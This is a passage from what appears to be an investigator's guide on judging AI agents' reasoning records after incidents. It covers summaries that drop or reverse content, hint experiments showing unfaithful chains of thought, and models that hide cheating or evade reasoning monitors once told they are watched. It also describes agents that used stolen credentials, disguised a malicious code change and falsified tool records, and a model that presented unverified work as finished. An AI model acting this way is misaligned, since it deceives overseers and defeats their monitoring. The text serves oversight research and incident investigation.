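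The type of error matters to an investigator as much as the rate. A reader can see that there is a problem when a model refuses to summarise a passage, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed this way on safety-related documents. It refused in 46.6% of cases and reversed the claim without notice in 1.3%. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim without notice in 46.9% of cases after a training stage in which it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, up from 6.2% before that stage. Readers of the reversed summaries would have believed the opposite of what the documents stated. Prompt instructions meant to prevent such changes did not solve the problem.

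This evidence is indirect. The documents averaged 264 words and imitated institutional reports, which are very different from an agent's working notes. Disagreeing with a claim about the world is also different from disapproving of a plan, and a summariser might accurately report a plan to steal credentials. The study is more directly relevant to agents that act on false beliefs. A false belief could show an investigator that a suspected attack was an accident, and false claims are among the things these models tended to alter.

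### How much a reader loses

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much a summary loses in practice. METR gave agents a main task and a second task to carry out secretly, such as copying a phrase into a file or installing software with a known security flaw. Another model, acting as a monitor, was told only about the main task. It read the transcript and estimated how likely the agent was to have been doing something else. METR set each monitor's alarm threshold so that it flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent had done only its main task.

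When GPT-5 succeeded at the hidden task, monitors caught it 52% of the time without seeing its reasoning and 80% of the time with the raw reasoning. METR's opening summary gives the increase as over 50 percentage points, apparently by mistake, since it is 28 points, or 54 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR had only summarised reasoning, and showing it to the monitors made less difference.

METR suggests that the summaries may have lost the useful parts of the reasoning, but also notes that monitors caught Claude very often without seeing any reasoning, which left little room for improvement. The two sets of runs differed in other ways too. Each included only runs in which the agent had succeeded and which the monitors could process, and at OpenAI's request METR used only OpenAI's models to monitor GPT-5 when its reasoning was visible. The experiment also had only six main tasks and nine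 hidden ones. It shows that raw reasoning helped a monitor a good deal in one case, but not how much of that help a summary would have preserved.

A better test would give the same monitor the same runs twice, once with the raw reasoning and once with the provider's summary of it. Providers have what they need to run this test, but outside researchers mostly don't, which affects the models they choose for experiments. Even OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compared the company's own models with outside ones that still gave access to the full text, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking. It found that monitoring the chain of thought worked far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Monitoring a summary presumably falls somewhere between the two, but that range is too wide to be very useful.

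There may be no single figure for how much a summary loses or adds. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which readers tried to predict whether a model's answer was correct. How much the summaries and full reasoning helped depended heavily on whether readers could see the prompt and how capable they were.

Someone who has both texts can also check a summary directly. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) does this for summaries that a model uses to continue a long piece of reasoning. The researchers apply fixed rules to pick out items such as numbers, coordinates and moves from each text, and then calculate two scores:

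share kept = items found in both texts ÷ items in the reasoning

bad-item rate = summary items that are absent from the reasoning or conflict with it ÷ items in the summary

Suppose the reasoning contains 20 items and the summary contains eight, seven from the reasoning and one invented. The summary has kept 35% of the reasoning's items, and 12.5% of its own items are invented. A provider could publish both percentages for its summariser without revealing any reasoning, which would be much better than a general assurance that the key ideas survive.

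However, neither score would show that a summary had left out the model's doubts. In the geometry example, the abandoned figure appears in both the reasoning and the summary, so it would count as correctly kept. A useful test for investigators would also have to record whether each statement was a guess, a conclusion or something the model later rejected.

### The case for using summaries

A summary is still worth reading in an investigation, because it is often the only account of the reasoning that an outsider can get, and it can be accurate on the main points. In the problem whose answer was 293, the summary gave the same calculation as the original reasoning, with the same coordinates and equations.

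Summaries are also much easier to read than raw reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's raw notes on the letters problem are mostly fragments and half-finished checks. Wijk and colleagues sometimes couldn't work out what a passage of raw reasoning meant, even with the full transcript. With a readable account, an investigator can at least learn roughly what the agent was doing at each stage.

Narrowing a request for the raw text can also help. A provider that won't release a whole transcript might agree to release, or to check, the ten minutes in which the summary mentions a set of credentials. A summary that mentions a plan to hide something deserves to be taken seriously, because models are known to soften unwelcome material and an invented confession would be surprising. If the summary mentions no such plan, that is much weaker evidence that there wasn't one.

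### Digests by the investigators' own agents

Access to raw reasoning doesn't remove the problem of summaries, because someone still has to read it all. Wijk and colleagues left much of that reading to their analysis agents, and their account of what went wrong is a useful warning for anyone planning to do the same.

Some of the errors were factual. An agent preparing an early chart missed a large amount of data, and the team did not notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The message classifier was so unreliable at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that the investigators combined the two categories in their chart.

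Other errors were matters of judgement, which are harder to spot. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues call its account substantially misleading, although they saw no outright lie.

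They then asked another analysis agent to review the episode, and it replied that the original write-up might have overstated the problem, because the attacking agent had approval from the message board and, for all it knew, from the repository's owner. But the board consisted of other agents taking part in the attack, so the second review moved the account further from the truth.

This is a good reason not to treat two digests from similar agents as independent evidence. Agents that share a model, as these did, are likely to interpret a passage in the same way, so their agreement may reflect only the model's habits. A model from a different developer would be a better second reader, though it could still have some of the same biases, and a person who reads the original passage would be better still.

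The charitable reading doesn't seem to be unique to that investigation. In METR's experiment, GPT-4o identified that an agent had downloaded and run a tool that searches for security weaknesses, but classed this as something that could be part of the agent's legitimate task. In another run, the agent put a secret phrase in its notes, searched the file to confirm it was there, and then added it again. Two GPT-5 monitors that could not see the agent's reasoning did not flag the run, and neither mentioned the odd search in its review. One estimated a 3% probability of a hidden task. METR found that most monitors were good at recounting events but often failed to identify them as suspicious.

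It would be sensible to ask analysis agents for actions and quotations, with their exact locations, and to leave the description of motive to people. Investigators can also test the agents on a few transcripts people have already read closely, including at least one with clear deception. If an agent describes that deception as a workaround, investigators will know that its other reports may also understate deception. They should still check the factual parts of the reports, starting with whether the agent read all the data it was supposed to.

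Checking a summary is slow. Wijk and colleagues found that passages of reasoning and messages from the board made little sense without a lot of surrounding context. They also found that the agents' reports were long, hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators worry that the anecdotes they received portrayed the attacking agents too favorably, or made their teamwork seem more impressive than it was.

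Better prompts helped somewhat, but the investigators still believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. However, they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time available without the agents. They accept being less confident in their understanding of this attack than they would be for an incident small enough to examine by hand.

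## How far the raw chain of thought reports what drove the action

The raw chain of thought is free of a summariser's omissions, but the model may have left things out too. Researchers usually test for this by planting a cue that affects the model's behaviour and checking whether the cue appears in the chain of thought. It appears in under 2% to over 90% of cases, depending on the model, the cue and the scoring. Raw reasoning is a better record of work the model had to do in writing, such as planning a long series of steps, than of why it chose one option over another.

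### Planting a cue and looking for it

The usual test is the hint experiment. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer. The researchers then check whether the model mentions the hint in its second run's reasoning. If it argues for C purely from the facts of the question, it has left out the probable cause of its answer.

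A fair test counts only the runs in which the cue had an effect, because a model that ignored the cue has no influence to report. Even a switch to C might be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) estimate the role of chance from switches to options that nobody hinted at:

share of switches due to the hint = 1 − q ÷ ((n − 2) × p)

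Here n is the number of options, p is the probability of switching to the hinted option, and q is the probability of switching to any of the others. Suppose that on 100 questions with four options, a model switches 30 times to the hinted option and 10 times in total to the other two. Chance seems to produce about 5 switches per option, so the hint explains about 25 of the 30. If the model mentions the hint in 9 of those 30 runs, the raw rate is 30%, and the corrected rate is 9 out of 25, or 36%.

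The experiment predates reasoning models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often on new questions, and cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across the tests. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

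In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an investigator shouldn't take long, careful-looking reasoning as a sign of candour.

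### What the newer tests add

The largest recent study, Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), makes the models look worse than it should. It ran over 9,000 trials on 11 models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Excluding one model with very few trials, the rates for individual models ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

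However, the 20.7% counts every trial that contained a hint, whether or not the model followed it. Mehta's outcome counts allow a rough correction. When the models weren't told to look for hints, they left the hint unmentioned in 3,008 trials. They chose the hinted wrong answer in only 382 of those trials and answered correctly in 2,101. Most of the unmentioned hints therefore had no visible effect, and the 20.7% isn't comparable with the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

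Some of the rates also probably do not describe raw reasoning. Mehta used a public interface, through which OpenAI does not release the raw text, so the 2.0% for GPT-5.2 most likely describes its visible answer. The scoring was crude too, because a program searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata" and nobody checked its results by hand. When the prompt told models to look for hints and there were none, the program counted a reported hint in 68.2% of trials. Mehta interprets this as over-reporting by the models, but the program would apparently also count a reply such as "I see no hints here".

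Comparing kinds of cue is more useful, because all of them were scored the same way. Models mentioned a claim attributed to a textbook in 71.8% of trials and a label marking one option as high-confidence in 36.4%. They followed a user's stated belief most often, at 45.5%, but mentioned it in only 43.6% of trials. An investigator who suspects that an agent did something because its user seemed to want it shouldn't expect to find that motive in the reasoning.

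The scoring method alone can greatly change the measured faithfulness rate. *Lie to Me* applied two methods to the same outputs and got rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore come entirely from how they were scored.

Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Helpful hints still affected the model, which rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one. An agent may likewise fail to report using accurate but improper information, such as a leaked password that works. Investigators can look for a similar drop in checking, such as an agent that normally tests its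 commands skipping the test before one of them.

Investigators should also compare the reasoning with what the agent told its user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines reasoning and answers separately for 12 open-weight models. *Lie to Me*, by the same author, reports that models' reasoning often showed awareness of a hint that their answers didn't mention, which is a good reason to insist on the raw reasoning text.

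A more recent model gives a less tidy result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning and judges whether a planted change influenced it. OpenAI's score for such a monitor combines two rates:

score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases it should flag and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. On this measure, Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. In tests involving patients' opinions and destructive actions, the planted change shifted Astra's behaviour, but Astra gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to it. In the test on patients' opinions, however, Astra cited the planted change in its final answers more often than Sol did, so Astra's final answer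 can mention a cause that its raw reasoning leaves out.

### Does the model use what it writes?

Other tests keep the question the same and change the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning after each step and made it answer immediately. If the answer is the same after one step as after ten, the last nine probably didn't affect it. They also inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. In the triangle problem, they would change the third side from 13 cm to 14 cm. A model that relies on its written reasoning should then answer 31 cm. If it still answers 30 cm, it either noticed the mistake or wasn't using that step.

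"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (Lanham et al., 2023) found that models relied heavily on their chain of thought in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models relied on it less in most of the tasks.

These tests can show that the model used its written reasoning, but not that the reasoning was complete. If corrupting a folder path in the reasoning sends an agent to the wrong folder, the agent was relying on that text, but the text may still omit that the user's impatience made it skip a check. The tests can also wrongly count an accurate explanation as unfaithful. A model may correctly describe how it reached an answer even if it didn't need to write the explanation to get there, much as a person can explain a sum they did in their head.

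Models also appear to leave out what drove their answers when researchers haven't planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of ordinary comparison questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the same question with the rivers swapped. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and argued for each answer. In some pairs, they gave different facts in the two arguments. The simplest explanation is that the model leaned towards yes or no first and then wrote an argument to fit.

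The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The second figure measures something different from the same model's 25% in the hint experiment, although it looks far better. The hint experiment counts only runs in which something had influenced the answer, while the comparison test counts all pairs, including the great majority in which the model knew the answer. An incident investigator is usually in the situation the hint experiment covers, since something did cause the action.

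### Work that has to be written down

The best objection to these findings is that the experiments use influences a model can act on without writing anything down. A language model can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next token. If a task takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, and the model would fail if it left out the important steps.

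In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe monitoring a model's chain of thought as a fragile opportunity for AI safety, and warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Serious harm usually takes planning, and a model that has to plan in writing will tend to reveal the plan.

Two 2025 studies support this. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer from reasoning that computes it. They made harmful tasks difficult enough to require the second kind. The models could then hide what they were doing only with a lot of help, such as detailed human-written instructions or repeated training against the monitor. METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, repeated the hint experiment with hints that took some work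 to use. When a model couldn't do that work without writing it out, its reasoning almost always showed that it had used the hint.

OpenAI found the same with a much stronger model. It gave GPT-6 Astra mathematics problems that took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve and asked it to solve them secretly while doing a software task. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected this every time. The monitor was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, and an investigator usually starts with less information than that. Even so, OpenAI has reasonable grounds to conclude that Astra can't hide long reasoning in innocent text.

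The attack on Hugging Face fits the argument well. Hundreds of agents had to choose targets, try commands, interpret failures and divide up the work over several days, and they wrote much of this down. Wijk and colleagues showed that some agents joined the attack after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. These passages are important evidence about what the agents understood, because an agent that recognises this has probably not mistaken the attack for its job.

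Reasoning that an agent had to write down to complete a task is good evidence of how it acted, but it is less conclusive about why, because the agent may not need to write down a preference to act on it. Suppose an agent that deleted a server folder first had to work out which directories were largest and which permissions it needed. It probably had to write that down. If the urgent tone of the request made it less cautious, it could have acted on that tone without mentioning it. The same is true of a habit it acquired in training. This necessary reasoning reveals motive only where the agent had to take the motive into account to do the task, for instance when it compared several plans by how well each would hide a theft.

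This also explains why difficulty has seemed to make the chain of thought more revealing in some studies and less revealing in others. Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, whereas OpenAI, testing a range of frontier models in 2025, found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A hint on a hard exam question lets the model avoid the difficulty, and the model can use it without extra writing. In METR's tests, using the hint was itself difficult. An investigator should therefore ask how hard it would have been for the suspected cause to influence the action, which is separate from how hard the whole task was.

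### How much a model can do without writing

The argument gets weaker as models become able to do more without written steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability by having a model answer competition mathematics problems without any working. It finds the difficulty at which the model is right half the time and expresses it as the time a strong student would need. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, AISI put Astra at 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol at 3.6 minutes. AISI noted that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

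In AISI's broader study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 for the earlier models. The two sets of figures differ, but in both the increase is roughly sevenfold or more.

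The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model is better at predicting text, which developers are already trying to improve. Some architectural changes have the same effect.

Half an hour of competition mathematics is much harder than deciding to delete a folder or reuse a password, so an investigator can't assume that a recent model had to write anything down before making such a simple decision. The argument that a model must write out its reasoning still applies to a campaign that takes hours of planning, but it no longer offers much assurance about any single command within that campaign.

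### Training that grades the reasoning

Developers can make reasoning less reliable by training on it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat. They then penalised it whenever a monitor found such a plan there. With strong enough pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to. After such training, reasoning that shows no bad intent is very weak evidence that the model had none.

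Light or accidental pressure seems to do less damage. OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during part of their training. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still aims to avoid grading reasoning because it expects that enough of this pressure would make the reasoning less informative.

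Training that rewards only the result may also have side effects on the reasoning. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at the scale it then used. By November 2026, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Greater control removes one reason to trust the reasoning record, though it doesn't mean that a model is hiding anything.

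Some researchers are trying to push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. Put simply, it rewards this quantity:

information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output before reading it − uncertainty after reading it

They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. This is encouraging for predicting harmful outputs. It is less clear that it solves the problem for investigators, because a rationalisation also helps a reader predict the output. If an agent writes "this folder is unused" before every folder deletion and at no other time, the line predicts deletion perfectly but may have nothing to do with the cause.

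The investigator should therefore ask the developer whether any stage of training rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning and, if so, whether that was intentional. Few outsiders can tell this from the transcript.

### When the model expects a reader

A model that has learned that somebody reads its reasoning might write it differently, just as people write differently in a diary and in a letter to their employer. Until recently, there was evidence that models would be bad at this. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models were bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning.

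GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models questions along with a rule for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain relevant words. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, Astra followed an instruction to fill its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk, then correctly answered an unrelated question. When OpenAI explicitly told Astra to evade monitors, it often got past monitors that read only its reasoning.

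Astra sometimes did this without being instructed to, which is more troubling for investigators. OpenAI ordered it to attack a decoy system and had a monitor read only its reasoning. The monitor caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message telling Astra that such a monitor was watching, without asking it to hide anything, and the monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. But in another test, where Astra was instructed to do badly on purpose, telling it that its reasoning was being monitored made no noticeable difference.

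The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a scorer to read their transcripts. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the flag by illegitimate means, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Puzzlingly, they still wrote openly in their reasoning about falsifying tool records, and Wijk and colleagues found no plans to doctor the reasoning itself.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can expect a hostile reader and still write frankly, but a search for plans to doctor the reasoning can find only the plans that agents wrote down. Most of the agents also ran on OpenAI's internal research model, so Astra may not be as frank. An investigator should check whether the prompt, or anything the agent read during the run, mentioned monitoring. If it did, a sudden drop in the amount of reasoning around the harmful action is itself worth noting.

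### Terse and private wording

Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors and uses unclear phrases more often. Its testers could generally follow the reasoning and expected some odd phrases to make sense with more context. They also saw early signs that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task, when many incidents happen.

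Very short reasoning is a more common problem with Astra than strange reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the decline in monitorability to Astra writing less and more often leaving its reasoning empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol largely disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of the same, longer length. The setting that controls how much a model reasons is therefore worth recovering from the logs, since an agent that ran at a low setting may have left out a cause of its action because it wrote so little.

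A model's wording can also make its action seem more respectable than it was. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the restriction. OpenAI considers this pattern consistent with more motivated reasoning, but doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Investigators can guard against this by describing the action from the tool calls before reading the agent's description of it.

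If a phrase is obscure, the investigator can look for other places where the same agent used it and see what the agent did next. The investigator should keep any guess at the meaning marked as a guess. For example, a reader could easily take "safe, go" as a considered judgment about risk when the agent meant only that the command would run without an error.

### From exam questions to day-long runs

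Nearly all the rates above come from short questions with one planted cue and one answer. Incidents tend to come from agents that work for hours, and nobody has measured faithfulness in the same way over runs that long. AISI, for example, did not complete tests of Astra as an agent and made no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

There are some reasons to expect more from a long run. The agent has to write more in order to keep track of its work, and a cause that operates throughout has many chances to appear. Suppose a motive influences ten separate decisions and the agent mentions it 25% of the time. If the mentions are independent, the chance of at least one is

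1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

If an agent mentions an influence in 2% of the decisions it affects, the chance that it does so at least once in ten decisions is only about 18%. This calculation treats the decisions as independent, which is also generous. If the agent never writes about a certain kind of influence, reading its reasoning for ten decisions reveals no more about that influence than reading it for one.

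A model's control over its reasoning also weakens as the reasoning gets longer. In AISI's December study, according to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use. An agent hiding something all day would probably reveal it at some point, so investigators should read the whole run where they can, including the dull parts.

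Long runs also make it harder to find what drove an action. A day-long transcript contains thousands of small decisions, many with a line of reasoning or none, and the harmful action may be one of them. Its cause may lie hours earlier. If the agent concluded in the morning that a server was part of its test environment, it may act on that conclusion all afternoon without repeating it. Compaction may keep the conclusion in the agent's context but drop the doubts that came with it. Hint experiments have no comparable gap between cause and action, since the cue and the answer are a few hundred words apart.

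The closest evidence from agents is METR's experiment with secret side tasks, in which monitors caught GPT-5 far more often when they could read its raw reasoning. But those agents were explicitly instructed to carry out the hidden task and had to keep it in mind while they worked. An agent influenced by a careless phrase in its prompt has nothing comparable to keep track of. Investigators can reasonably treat the hint experiments as a warning that the reasoning may omit a cause, but they shouldn't take 25%, or any other single rate, as the probability that an agent in their own case would have mentioned it.

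### Leaving out a cause and stating a false one

An agent can leave out a cause of its action without writing anything false. Suppose it deletes a folder partly because the folder is large and partly because the user sounded impatient, but writes only about the size. Its account is incomplete, but an investigator can still build on it because the stated reason is real. If the size played no part and the agent would have deleted a small folder just as readily, the stated reason is false and points the investigator to the wrong remedy, such as a rule that protects large folders.

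Hint experiments mostly count runs where the model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Many of these runs probably involve false reasons as well, because a model that switches from B to C on a hint and then argues for C from first principles is presenting that argument as its reason for choosing C. It's hard to be sure in any one case, since the hint may have prompted the model to reconsider C and the argument it found may then have convinced it. The comparison questions are better evidence of false reasons, because the model's arguments for two contradictory answers can't both be what decided them.

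After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it. About 99% of the replies confirmed noticing one, yet Mehta classes 317 of the 382 cases where a model followed the hint without mentioning it as denials. Both figures can be right if most of those models admitted seeing the hint but denied that it had affected them, though Mehta doesn't spell this out. If so, asking the agent afterwards would tend to turn an omission into a false statement. Some of the denials may have been accurate, since a model can also pick the hinted wrong answer by mistake.

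Omissions and false reasons also call for different checks. To guard against omissions, the investigator can list possible causes from the prompt, the tool outputs and what the developer knows about training before reading the reasoning. A cause can then stay on the list even if the agent never mentions it. A false reason is harder to detect by reading, because it may be well argued and consistent with the rest of the transcript. An agent may also report its beliefs accurately after reaching them through a biased reading of the evidence, as in the case of Claude Mythos 5. Its account of its reasoning can then be faithful, but the investigator still needs to explain why it held the belief.

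## Testing the stated reason

Rereading the record rarely settles whether the stated reason caused the action, so investigators need tests that could show that it didn't. One test uses only the transcript, but most of the others require the same version of the model and a record complete enough to restart the model partway through the incident. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had the transcripts but not the main model, so they could run almost none of these tests.

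It helps to list the rival explanations before testing, because each test can distinguish between only some of them. For example, an agent that wrote "this folder is unused" and then deleted a folder of backups may have acted on that belief. It may instead have skipped a check because the user was impatient, and written the remark only as a justification.

### Checking the reasoning against the action

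If an agent reasons that it should ask before deleting anything and then deletes a folder, its stated plan can't explain the deletion. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) uses a second model to look for such mismatches in finished transcripts. The second model runs a fixed series of checks and stops at the first problem it finds. It first checks whether the reasoning addresses the question at all, then whether the reasoning is contradictory or incoherent. It then checks whether the answer goes against the reasoning's conclusion or ignores a consideration the reasoning raised, and finally whether the reasoning is too thin to have produced such a specific answer. Doubts, changes of mind and wrong answers don't count as inconsistencies.

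Santano tested the scanner on 60 transcripts, many of them edited to contain a known mismatch. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 96% of the scanner's flags were correct, but it found only 71% of the mismatches and none of the cases where the reasoning contradicted itself. The absence of flags is therefore only weak evidence that a transcript has no mismatch.

On ordinary safety tests, the scanner flagged between 0% and 26% of transcripts, depending on the model and the test. The 26% was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose transcripts were flagged mostly because the reasoning looked too thin. But Google's interface had returned only a summary of that reasoning, so the missing detail may have been lost in summarising. One flagged DeepSeek transcript contained no reasoning at all. An investigator should check whether a flagged transcript contains the full reasoning, a summary or none before treating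 the flag as a fact about the model.

Real mismatches can be very informative. Bakker and Anwar collect published examples, including runs in which models reasoned that they had to escalate a problem and then carried on with the task. In other runs, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised in its reasoning that it lacked the tools it needed, but presented unverified work as finished in its final response. That rules out the innocent explanation that the model hadn't noticed.

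The check is of little use in the case of the deleted folder, because deleting a folder follows naturally from thinking it is unused. Santano acknowledges that consistent reasoning may still be a justification that played no part in the decision.

### Pausing the run to ask

Investigators can also cut the transcript off just before the action, insert a question and collect several replies. They need the original model for this, since another model's replies show only how that model reads the transcript.

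Asking the agent about facts works better than asking about its motives. Suppose that, when asked what the folder contains, the agent usually answers "probably backups". That suggests the information was available to it at that point, which makes its stated belief that the folder was unused look doubtful. Unlike an answer to "Why are you deleting it?", this evidence doesn't depend on the agent understanding its own motives. But even a factual question may prompt the agent to work out something it hadn't considered during the run, so a correct answer is better evidence of what it could have known than of what it had in mind.

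The answers are sensitive to wording and circumstances, and Anthropic used this. It asked the same question at many points in a run, compared the answers after harmful and harmless actions, and sometimes described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. If the answer changes with the audience, as it did to some extent for Claude Mythos 5, something other than the evidence is affecting it. Anthropic also confronted models with their own earlier answers. It argues that when two answers conflict, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believes, though a model might honestly revise an estimate when challenged.

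A model may also confess because the questioner seems to expect it. Investigators can check for this by making the same accusation about a part of the transcript where the agent did nothing wrong. If the model confesses there too, its confession to the real offence is very weak evidence.

Even an accurate answer may not come from self-knowledge. In *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, models' ratings of their own harmfulness followed their measured behaviour as training made them worse and then better. But the models may have learned a description of themselves along with the behaviour, without any access to the process that produced that behaviour.

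### Showing the evidence to a fresh instance

An agent that mistakes a live system for a test system may be unable to tell them apart, or it may be misreading evidence it could normally interpret. To find out which, Anthropic showed each tool output from an incident to a new instance of the same model, without the rest of the run, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. If the new instance usually answers correctly, the model is able to tell them apart, and something in the original agent's context changed how it read the evidence. Anthropic concluded this about Mythos 5.

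An agent may have a good reason to disagree with a fresh instance that lacks its instructions. Suppose those instructions make a simulation 19 times as likely as a real system, and one output is three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulation. The odds are still more than 6 to 1 in favour of a simulation, so the agent is right to keep believing it is in one, even though the fresh instance is right to label the output as real. After three independent outputs of this strength, the odds of a simulation fall to 19 to 27, and a real system is the better guess. An agent that has seen dozens of such outputs without changing its mind is not weighing the evidence properly.

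A fairer comparison would give the fresh instance the original instructions and all the outputs so far, leaving out only the agent's own reasoning and actions. If the fresh instance then recognises the real system, the error most likely came from the course the agent had already committed to.

### Rerunning the model after one change

Resampling is the closest of these tests to a controlled experiment. Investigators go back to a point before the action, change one thing (the evidence, the instructions or the reasoning), and let the model continue many times. If the action then becomes much rarer, whatever they changed probably helped cause it.

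Suppose the user who wanted space on the server had written, "I need this done in ten minutes." A test of that deadline might look like this:

- Hypothesis: the deadline made the agent delete the folder without checking it.
- Edit: remove the deadline and leave everything else in the request alone.
- Control edit: reword the deadline without changing its meaning, to see whether any change to the sentence has an effect.
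- Runs: 40 with the original request and 40 with each edit, all at the original settings. Each run restarts straight after the request, because later reasoning may already reflect the deadline.
- Outcome: the agent deletes the folder without first looking inside it. A grader that doesn't know which version it is reading counts this from the tool calls.

The results below are invented. The intervals show the range of underlying rates that fit each count reasonably well.

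| Version of the request | Deletions in 40 runs | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| Deadline reworded | 29 | 73% | 57% to 84% |
| Deadline removed | 12 | 30% | 18% to 45% |

The investigators mainly want to know how much difference the deadline made:

difference = 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45

standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.10

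95% confidence interval = 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.10 ≈ 0.25 to 0.65

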